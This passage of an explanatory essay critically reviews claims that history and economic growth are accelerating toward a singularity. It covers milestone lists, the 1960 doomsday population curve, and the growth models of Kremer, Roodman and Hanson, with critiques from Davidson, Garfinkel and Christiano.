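Korotayev takes 2029, the year in which the formula gives an infinite rate of change, as a rough sign of when the pattern breaks. It has to break before then, because no real rate can become infinite. He compares it to world population, which followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s and then began to slow, decades before the year in which its formula would have made it infinite. He thinks technological and economic change has already begun to slow in the same way. Panov also went on to study the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

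The years since 1995 offer a modest test of the curve. Starting from the last entry on Modis's list, Korotayev's equation puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) adds only one milestone to the list, the emergence of AI in 2023. The smartphone or gene editing might also be added, but it would be hard to find four developments that rank with the industrial revolution. The curve therefore seems to be failing already, as Korotayev predicted.

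Modis has his own argument for a slowdown. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap after it, so closely spaced milestones add more. He also assumes that total complexity follows an S-curve, as a population does when it approaches the limit of its food supply. The complexity added by each new milestone therefore rises, peaks and falls along a bell curve.

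Modis fitted this bell curve to thirteen milestones, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to the internet. The curve peaks between the internet and AI, the fourteenth milestone, so on this view we are living at the moment of fastest change. The next milestone should arrive around 2050 to 2052, the one after that around 2085 to 2092, and later ones at still longer intervals.

This is a bold conclusion to draw from the data. Modis doesn't measure complexity separately. He derives it from the gaps between milestones, which requires treating the control of fire and the internet as equally important. He also notes that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a pure exponential, so the evidence for a departure from that curve comes from the last few points. An exponential and an S-curve are almost identical until the S-curve nears its middle, so the future half of the bell curve is mostly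 an assumption. An earlier version of his method predicted a milestone, possibly AI, around 2033. By his own dating, AI arrived ten years before that, after a gap of 28 years instead of 38. Change came faster than he predicted, though the gap is still longer than Korotayev's hyperbola gives.

His way of dating milestones raises another problem. Modis collected 128 events from several sources, including Sagan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the chatbot ChatGPT, whose list he checked and edited. For one version of the analysis, he took the 56 events that appeared at least twice, grouped them into periods that get longer towards the past, and averaged the dates in each period to get a single date. If each period supplies at most one date and the recent periods are much shorter, the gaps between dates will tend to shrink towards the present whatever the events are. Averaging also shifts the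 dates, and in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis warns that the asteroid collision that ended the age of the dinosaurs may look misdated for this reason. The list that Korotayev analysed dates it to 54.6 million years ago, whereas Panov dates it to 66 million.

### Do people simply remember more recent events?

All these analyses start from lists of important events, and people know more about the recent past. The table below sorts Modis's 27 milestones, in the version Korotayev used, into tenfold spans of time.

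| Years before 2000 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |

Every span except those in the last two rows contains about three milestones. This is the whole pattern behind the straight line on Kurzweil's chart and the hyperbola in Korotayev's equation. It could mean that history really has accelerated, or that people who write such lists pick a few events from the last century, a few from the last thousand years, a few from the last ten thousand, and so on.

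Suppose someone in 2000 picks three events from each tenfold span of years before the present, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The events fall 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years ago, and the gaps between them are 536, 249, 115, 54, 24 and 12 years. Each gap is about half the one before, and the series converges on 2000. Someone who did the same in 1900 would choose different events but get the same gaps, and would conclude that history was converging on 1900, because the acceleration comes entirely from how the events are chosen. The fitted date for Modis's actual list is 2029 rather than 2000 because the last two spans contain fewer milestones than the rest. That could reflect a slowdown, or just caution about events too recent to judge.

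In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines historians in 1525 looking back on the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years later. Since the gap had halved, they might have expected history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber knows how tempting such extrapolation is, because he presents his own list in which the time left before a final date keeps halving, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa through the invention of writing and of printing in China. It converges on about 2040. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggests that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to exponentially longer spans of time as they look further back. That would explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near.

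Adams and Panov each calculated that history would reach a climax soon after the time of writing. Adams, writing in 1909, put it in 1921, and Panov, who presented his calculation in 2003, put it in 2004. If the acceleration were real and the lists of milestones unbiased, the date should be the same no matter when the calculation is made. The comparison is rough because the two used different methods.

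The choice of events also depends on who is choosing. Between 55 million and 2 million years ago, Modis's milestones are the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan, the split between humans and chimpanzees, and the first stone tools. These follow our own branch of the tree of life, and a list of major events in beetle history would look different. Adams came close to this point but did not apply it to his own theory. He imagined an ape reviewing its past and remarked that, to the ape as to us, "the phase to which he belonged was the last and briefest".

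Modis takes the objection seriously. He recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He answers that the most important events are not forgotten, and that his forecast depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for memory to be reliable. He adds that people recognise most great milestones at once, and recognised nuclear energy even before it arrived. But nuclear energy is an awkward example because it never reorganised the economy as people expected. If people choose milestones as soon as they happen, they may include events that later generations would leave out.

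Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked the events himself with the chart of fifteen lists, which also shows that the pattern survives a good deal of disagreement about what belongs on a list. The chart doesn't resolve the objection about memory. Almost all of the compilers were looking back from the late twentieth century, and many relied on the same general body of textbooks and museums, so they would share any tendency to see the recent past in more detail. Adding more lists from the same period cannot remove a bias common to all of them. The agreement between Modis and Panov has the same weakness, even though their sources were entirely separate. Lists written in 1500, 1700 and 1900 would be a much better test.

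The objection shows only that a list of milestones would look like this whether or not history had accelerated. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that connects the milestones to population, which people can count. World population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a factor of 2.67 each time. A larger population has more potential inventors, so the rate of invention might well rise in proportion to it. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the two factors have to agree if population and milestones both follow hyperbolas that end in the same year. Still, the population did grow faster and faster for thousands of years, and that doesn't depend on which inventions people now remember.

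## Acceleration measured by population and output

Population gives a cleaner test of acceleration than a list of milestones, because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the most famous attempt in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In early October 2026, five weeks before that date, world population is a little over eight billion.

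The exact day was surely a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Roodman thinks Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who led the work, and his colleagues chose a Friday the 13th with tongue in cheek. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, however, presented von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race" and described his equations as earnest.

The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the same date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If they were right, the population curve is better evidence than the milestone calculations of Adams and Panov, which each put the climax of history shortly after they were made.

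Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the shape of the curve. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the animals compete for the same food. But people can talk to each other and cooperate, so they suggested that humanity behaves like a single player in a game against nature, and that the player gets stronger as more people join. In that case, a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate.

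### The equation and its end date

Write *y* for the size of the population, or of the economy. The equation for this kind of growth is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount added per year, and *s* and *B* are constants. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, which is s · y^B. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is *s* at any size, and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. When *B* is 1, for example, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. Economists call *B* the scale effect.

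The solution, starting from a size y₀ at time zero, is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s · B · t)^(−1/B)

As *t* increases, the expression in brackets shrinks, and it reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B) / (s · B). Zero raised to a negative power is infinite, so this is the end date. The starting growth rate is s · y₀^B, which allows a much simpler version:

time left = 1 / (B × growth rate)

Suppose *B* is 1 and a population of 100 is growing at 1% a year. It would become infinite after 100 years. It reaches 200 after 50 years, when its growth rate is 2%. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into the century.

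The 1960 estimates gave a *B* of almost exactly 1. The fitted formula for population was 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left until 2026.87. The table compares this formula with the population series that Roodman later compiled. The formula's figures and all the growth rates are calculated from these two sources.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
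|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 | 13% | 1.1% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted. According to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead of schedule around 1994, roughly halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Roodman's figures put the actual and predicted populations about level by then. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's around 1975. Because the population had built up a lead in the 1960s, the formula took almost twenty years to catch up, so the totals alone would have made the law appear to hold long after it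 had broken.

The formula also fails in the distant past. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first single human 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that this is far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe.

### Kremer: more people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer replaced the vague explanation of cooperation with a precise one in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993). He combined two older ideas. One was the Malthusian trap, in which better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. The other was the economist Simon Kuznets's 1960 argument that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everyone. A million farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, even though only one can use any particular plough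 at a time.

The simplest version of the model takes three steps:

1. Output depends on technology *A* and population *P*: Y = A · P^a. Land is fixed, so *a* is less than 1, and each extra worker adds less than the last.
2. Population rises or falls until income per person, Y/P, is back at subsistence. This means that population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology. If *a* is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
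3. Each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.

The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to population size, which is the doomsday equation with *B* equal to 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people.

Kremer tested this on a population series reaching back a million years by checking whether the growth rate was higher in periods that began with a larger population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer's estimate of *B* for the years up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A *B* of zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, is about eleven standard errors below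 Kremer's estimate.

This result shows that population and its growth rate rose together, but not which caused which, or whether something else drove both. That makes Kremer's other test more interesting. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated groups of people who had much the same technology. The largest group lived in Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by those in the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and a very small group on Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people have more ideas, the larger groups should have advanced faster.

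By about 1500, when the regions were coming back into contact, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. Europe, Asia and Africa had iron, ocean-going ships and gunpowder. The Americas had farming and large cities but no iron tools. Australians and Tasmanians both lived by hunting and gathering, but the Tasmanians had simpler tools and no boomerang. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

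The strength of this test is that the sea fixed the size of each region, so technology can't have caused it. Luck is also a poor explanation, because only one of the 120 possible rankings of the five regions matches the prediction. But a larger region has advantages besides more inventors. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), emphasises that Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, and that crops spread easily from east to west through similar climates. His explanation predicts much the same ranking as Kremer's. The test supports the view that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but it can't give a value for *B*.

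Roodman considered fitting the equation to each region separately but gave up the idea. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so a separate fit for it would add little to the world fit, and his source has population figures for the Americas at only seven dates up to and including 1500.

### How the early figures are made

The regional data are weak, and the world data have limits too. Roodman's preferred series for world output starts in 10,000 BCE but has only eight observations before the year 1. He calculates output by multiplying estimates of population and income per person, neither of which is measured directly.

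The population estimates come from ancient censuses where these exist, and elsewhere partly from judgements about how many people a given kind of farming could support. Published figures for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's numbers. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Mistakes can also survive for a long time. Roodman found that a 1984 estimate of half a million early humans should have been almost ten million, given its author's assumptions about area and density, and the author agreed that there was probably an error.

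Income per person is even harder to estimate. Roodman starts from the subsistence figure of $400 a year and takes $467 for the year 1 and $453 for the year 1000 from Maddison. For dates in between, he assumes that income moved in step with population. This produces at least one known error. Incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but income per person in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

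For most of history, the output series is essentially the population series expressed in dollars. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1000, output rises 75-fold, with population growing by a factor of 66 and income per person by a factor of only 1.13. A good fit to output therefore doesn't independently confirm a good fit to population. Testing whether technology raised population is also somewhat circular when the figures are partly based on the assumption that it did.

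These figures don't show a smooth acceleration either. World population tripled between 1000 BCE and 200 BCE, growing by about 0.14% a year. Over the next 1,200 years it grew by only about 0.05% a year, although under the simple equation its much larger size should have raised the growth rate. The fall of Rome and repeated epidemics may explain the shortfall, but a long slowdown followed by a sudden speed-up also fits the researcher Ben Garfinkel's view that history consists of a few periods of roughly steady growth.

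### Roodman adds chance to the model

A smooth curve cannot include the Black Death or the fall of Rome. Earlier researchers treated such events as errors around the curve, but in a system with feedback a shock changes everything after it. A plague that kills a third of humanity also removes a third of the possible inventors, so the next inventions come later. Roodman dealt with this by borrowing methods that financial economists use for share prices, which move partly by trend and partly at random. Informally, his equation is

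growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

where *y* is world output and δ (delta) allows for depreciation, such as knowledge that people lose. The shocks occur continuously and feed into later growth. He tested the method on simulated histories for which he knew the true value of *B*. The estimates scattered less than half as widely as those from the kind of method Kremer used.

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. He had doubts about the figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, some of which describe a time before language had fully developed. He also suspected that yearly figures after 1950 would mix short-term business cycles into a series whose earlier points are centuries apart.

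| Data start | Figures after 1950 | Scale effect *B* | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last row, where the standard error of *B* is 0.05. With a *B* of 0.55, the growth rate rises by almost half each time the economy doubles. The 95% range for the year of explosion is 2047 plus or minus 16 years. He had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output possible rather than certain, but in the fitted model the probability of avoiding it, starting from output in 2019, is about 1 in 10^69.

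Roodman tested how much the uncertainty about ancient output matters by scaling the early figures down, and then up, by amounts that reflect it. The median year moved only between 2050 and 2043, because a proportional error in a few distant points hardly changes the slope of a line through twelve thousand years. The test covers only errors that all go in the same direction, not a mistaken shape such as a slowdown or take-off that never happened.

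Roodman also generated 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Most of the actual observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, so real history looks typical of what the model produces. The fit is good, but he chose the parameters to match the same observations. The simulations also vary so much that a match near their middle doesn't show that the model predicts history precisely. In one of a smaller batch, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't done so by 5000 CE.

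The model does worse on a harder test, predicting each observation from the earlier ones alone. When it is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions, so growth was surprisingly fast. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them include the early industrial revolution. The four observations since 1990 are all low. If the equation were right, high and low surprises would come in random order. By Roodman's statistical test, a pattern this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

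When fit to the yearly figures starting in 1 million BCE, the model gives a population as small as the first one in the data about a 98% chance of never taking off. One equation with fixed constants probably can't describe both a million years of near-stagnation and the few thousand years since, though our ancestors may have been extremely lucky.

### Why 2047 is too early

The formula for the time left can be used to check the median date of 2047. Leaving out shocks and depreciation, an economy growing at 3% a year with a *B* of 0.55 would reach the explosion in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which is 2080 counting from 2019. To reach it by 2047, only 28 years after 2019, the economy would already have to be growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. That is about twice as fast as in Roodman's own series, where world output grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% over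 the previous nine years.

The mismatch arises because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy, not directly from how fast it has recently grown. For thousands of years, growth sped up as the economy got bigger, and the economy of 2019 was by far the biggest, so the model predicts record growth. The slow decades since 1990 lower the estimates somewhat, but they are only a few of the 35 observations.

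Adding more recent data also moves the predicted date later. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years away, so 19 more years of data had brought the explosion only three years closer. Using an older set of output estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, also ending in 2000, he got 2022, when growth turned out to be ordinary.

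Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, tested how much this overestimate affects the date when growth would reach 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth. The original model gave a median date of 2043 and predicted growth of about 7% for 2020. When he started the model from 3.5%, close to the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. When he started it from 2%, the usual rate in the richest countries, the date moved to 2110 or later. He warned that these corrections could go too far if recent decades have been unusually slow. Still, the original date was so early mainly because the model overestimated present growth.

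### The demographic transition breaks the loop

The model's error since the 1960s has a fairly clear cause. In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output leads to more people. The last link held in a Malthusian world, where parents with more food raise more children, but it no longer does. Over the last century and a half, first in the richer countries and then almost everywhere, people have had fewer children as they became richer and as fewer of their children died. Demographers call this the demographic transition.

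Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people hold their numbers steady with a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". It would have to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, births per woman fell by almost exactly half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Average income more than quadrupled over the same period. Some governments pushed hard for smaller families, but in most of the world the birth rate fell without a peoplo-stat.

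Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor's explanation for the change. As technology advances, employers pay more for educated workers, so parents put their money and time into educating a few children instead of raising many. If Galor is right, the technology that had allowed the population to grow eventually gave people a reason to have smaller families, which weakened the feedback.

Output can still feed back into technology in other ways, since a richer world can train more scientists and build more laboratories even if its population is constant. Roodman shows why this could be powerful with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice the workers and equipment produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again. The next round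 has four times as much to invest and raises output from 4 to 36, and the round after that raises it to 1,764. Growth accelerates, with output multiplying by 4, then 9, then 49.

The example assumes that doubling investment in research doubles the resulting progress. Roodman finds that growth can still explode when new ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too steeply. Davidson agrees that this is mathematically possible with a constant population, but says it requires more extreme assumptions, which fit badly with a century in which growth in the leading economies did not accelerate.

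Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models. In these, each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers. Such models can explain the acceleration before about 1900, when higher output led to more people, and the steady growth afterwards, when it no longer did. They predict that economic growth will gradually slow if the world's population stops growing.

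This seems the better account of the last century, but it also has a problem. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7%. If growth in income per person depends on a rising population, it should have slowed. Davidson would answer that the number of researchers kept rising exponentially because a growing share of workers went into research. That explains past growth, but the share can't rise forever.

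### Instability or a forecast?

Roodman set out to provide what psychologists call an outside view, a forecast based on how often something has happened before rather than on the details of the present case. The usual inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. Roodman thinks the long record should make people less confident of that, but he does not predict infinite output in 2047.

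Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. The equation assumes that inventions spread instantly, but real ones take years. Including this delay would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The model also assumes that people invest the same share of their income however strange conditions become. Its most serious omission is natural resources. When Roodman added resources that economic activity uses up, output in one simulation shot upward as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out.

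He concludes from this that the human economy is unstable. If every input to production both depends on output and contributes to it, a small disturbance can push the economy steadily further from a constant level of output and, under most assumptions, from a constant growth rate. Two of his simulated economies differ only in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills, which are 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first stagnates for thousands of years and then grows explosively, while the second slowly decays. In his view, economists get steady growth in their models mainly by assuming that something important, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

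The claim that growth is unstable is more modest than a predicted date, and the record supports it better. Growth rates have changed by large factors more than once, and models that fit the last two centuries badly misdescribe the ten thousand years before them. But the claim and the date both depend on the same feedback between population and output. If higher output no longer leads to more people, one of the forces driving acceleration is gone, and the steady growth of rich countries looks less likely to be temporary.

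Davidson thinks Roodman's model shows that growth could accelerate dramatically, but is otherwise not very informative. By default he trusts the semi-endogenous models. He would switch to Roodman's if something made population depend on output again, such as a return to Malthusian conditions, human cloning, or AI that could do the work of people. But Roodman's model is fitted to thousands of years of data on farming populations, and can't be used to predict when that will happen.

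## Growth modes: history as a few steady regimes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the same long record into a few periods of steady growth, with a large jump in speed between them. He calls these periods growth modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), and finds three since the earliest humans: hunting, farming and industry. The doubling time stays the same within a mode, so growth accelerates overall only because each new mode is faster than the last.

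A new mode begins as a tiny sector inside the old economy. Suppose an old sector of 1,000 units doubles every 100 years and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every 10. After 50 years the new sector has only 32 units and the old one 1,414. After 100 years it has 1,024 against 2,000, and after 150 years it has 32,768 against 2,828. Each sector has grown at a constant rate, but the growth rate of the whole economy has risen from about 0.7% a year to 6.7%. Most fast-growing sectors never get this far. Hanson notes that they almost always slow down as the size of the total economy begins to limit them.

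He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output, most of them DeLong's. The table shows his preferred fit, from the May 2000 revision of his paper. The speed-ups come from simple division.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times |
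| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The first row gives the growth of the largest animal brains, not of an economy. Hanson includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until brains reached human size.

Hanson's doubling times changed between drafts. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short announcement from June of that year, gives 15 years for the current mode. The March 2000 version, which the programmer Hal Finney quotes in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney 2000), gives 130,000 years for hunting. The later 2000 version gives 224,000, because Hanson had by then replaced DeLong's oldest population figures. The numbers for farming and industry are almost the same in both 2000 versions.

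### Sharp and gradual transitions

In the simplest form of the model, total output is the sum of the modes. That form needs four modes to fit the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, since it seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution slow enough. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for things that can partly substitute for each other:

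total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. If *a* is very large, the total is whichever mode is larger. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and *a* sets how strongly the weights depend on size. The next table, calculated from the formula, gives the new mode's weight when it is still a tenth as large as the old one.

| Value of *a* | Weight of the new mode |
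|---|---|
| 2.4 (hunting to farming) | 0.4% |
| 1 (simple addition) | 9% |
| 0.094 (farming to industry) | 45% |

With *a* at 2.4, farming barely affects the growth rate until it has nearly caught up with hunting, and then it takes over quickly. With *a* at 0.094, industry raises growth while it is still small, but farming keeps holding growth back long after industry has overtaken it. In Hanson's explanation, farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

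"Sharp" here means short relative to the new mode's doubling time. On Hanson's figures, growth took about 2,400 years to get from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the farming rate, which is less than three farming doublings. The same part of the industrial transition takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, which is 68 industrial doublings. So industry is not yet a steady regime in the preferred fit. Although the model is built from steady modes, it describes a slow, smooth acceleration over the whole period with good statistics.

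### A doubling time of two weeks

Hanson uses the past speed-ups in growth to estimate how large the next one might be. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which makes it about 67 million times larger. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had between two million BCE and 2040.

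The narrow range comes from only three numbers, one of which concerns brains. The four-mode sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and its past jumps imply a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The March 2000 version had no brain-size row, and its earliest jump, from a very slow first mode to hunting, was only about tenfold. A jump of that size would make the next doubling time seven months. That slow mode disappeared when Hanson changed the data. In the April 2000 abstract, he says that each mode was over a hundred times faster than the last "if we count" brains as an earlier mode.

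The hunting mode also has weak support. Hanson's two population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE are about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago. Roodman objects that the first comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of modern people, who may have been a small part of the population alive then. The second is the 1984 estimate that should have been almost ten million. The corrected figure is higher than the four million usually assumed for 10,000 BCE, so the figures would no longer show steady growth through the hunting age.

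The date is even harder to predict. Output doubled about 8.9 times because of hunting and 7.6 times because of farming, and had already doubled more than 9.2 times because of industry. If modes end after similar amounts of growth, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Only the 16 doublings of brain size gave a future date, 2072. Counting how much each mode grows while it dominates gave 2067, 2075 or 2120 instead. Hanson concluded that a new mode was likely within a century, and his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* shortened this to about seventy years.

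He was open about how speculative this is. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, with a doubling time in days rather than years.

### Testing the preferred fit

In the preferred fit, industry overtakes the old economy in 2020. Finney asked whether this meant that farming was still producing more than industry in 2000, which seemed wrong. The May version concedes that the names can't be taken literally, because much of the economy outside farming must still belong to the "old" mode, so comparing farm and factory output can't test the 2020 date.

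The growth rate is easier to check. Finney also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years, and Hanson answered that the growth rate halfway through a transition is only half its final rate. By that reasoning, world output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020. The formula, applied year by year, gives growth of about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series output only doubled.

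Part of this gap comes from the data. DeLong multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied products, while Roodman makes no such adjustment. The same allowance after 2000 would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, still below the model's prediction. The model also predicted that growth would keep rising during those years, but it did not.

Hanson ran his own test by fitting the models to data up to 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. Output rose 37-fold. The four-mode sum predicted 35-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the industrial takeover in 2060. Once he had refitted the preferred model to the full data, it predicted too much growth for the twenty-first century. Hanson was reassured that its estimate of industry's final doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years with the shorter data to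 6.3 with the full set. But world output has never grown at the 11 or 12% a year that this requires, and the two-week forecast starts from that rate. Starting from a more realistic doubling time of 20 years and dividing by 150 gives seven weeks. That is almost as extraordinary, so the forecast's plausibility depends almost entirely on whether another hundredfold jump is likely.

### One curve or several regimes?

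Hanson compared his modes with a single hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly disadvantages the hyperbola because, unlike Roodman's model, it doesn't allow for random shocks.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examines the evidence for a single curve by testing Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examines archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not yet analysed, and finds the best-grounded ones slightly at odds with the hypothesis.

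Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel finds almost no sign that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition explains the record at least as well. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much premodern growth came from innovation. His main conclusion is that we know very little about growth before 1500, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it was steady.

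The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the comments on Garfinkel's post, but drew a different conclusion. The standard figures show faster growth between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. That difference could disappear if the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, and he thinks the real error could easily be larger. But the slow growth from 1 to 1500 is also some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration. If the figures are worthless, both sides lose evidence, and he falls back on whichever account was more plausible beforehand.

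Christiano prefers the single curve, partly because it is simpler. Hanson's preferred fit has eight adjustable numbers: a level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and two values of *a*. Roodman's model has four. A model with twice as many adjustable numbers ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also says that three separate exponentials fit the centuries after 1500 very badly, and that this is the period with the most reliable data. Hanson avoids the problem by making the industrial transition so gradual, but this makes his model look much more like a single curve.

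Christiano concedes that farming could have caused a real break. If total food is what people find plus what they grow, growth changes once the amount they grow becomes large. He sees no equally good reason for a break at the industrial revolution, for which historians have offered many causes. Another commenter found specific causes more convincing than a general feedback loop. Christiano replied that with too many such causes, history begins to look continuous again.

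Roodman's reply to Garfinkel was mainly about how to settle such a question. He thought Garfinkel focused too much on whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, since a weaker scale effect, like the one Roodman estimated, also produces acceleration. He also argued that we can't tell which account fits better without stating what kind of errors each one allows. If any gap between curve and data counts as noise, even the Manhattan skyline fits the history of population. To be testable, a model must include an expected size for its errors and the assumption that one error does not predict the next.

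Roodman's own model fails this test, because its high and low surprises come in runs. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he knows of no simple set of equations that produces episodes by itself. Roodman points out that in Hanson's model, all the modes already exist two million years ago, and each takes a different time to become visible. Taken literally, the model implies that an industrial sector that doubles every 6.3 years was about 10^48 times smaller a thousand years ago. The model describes how a new mode takes over but doesn't explain how it begins.

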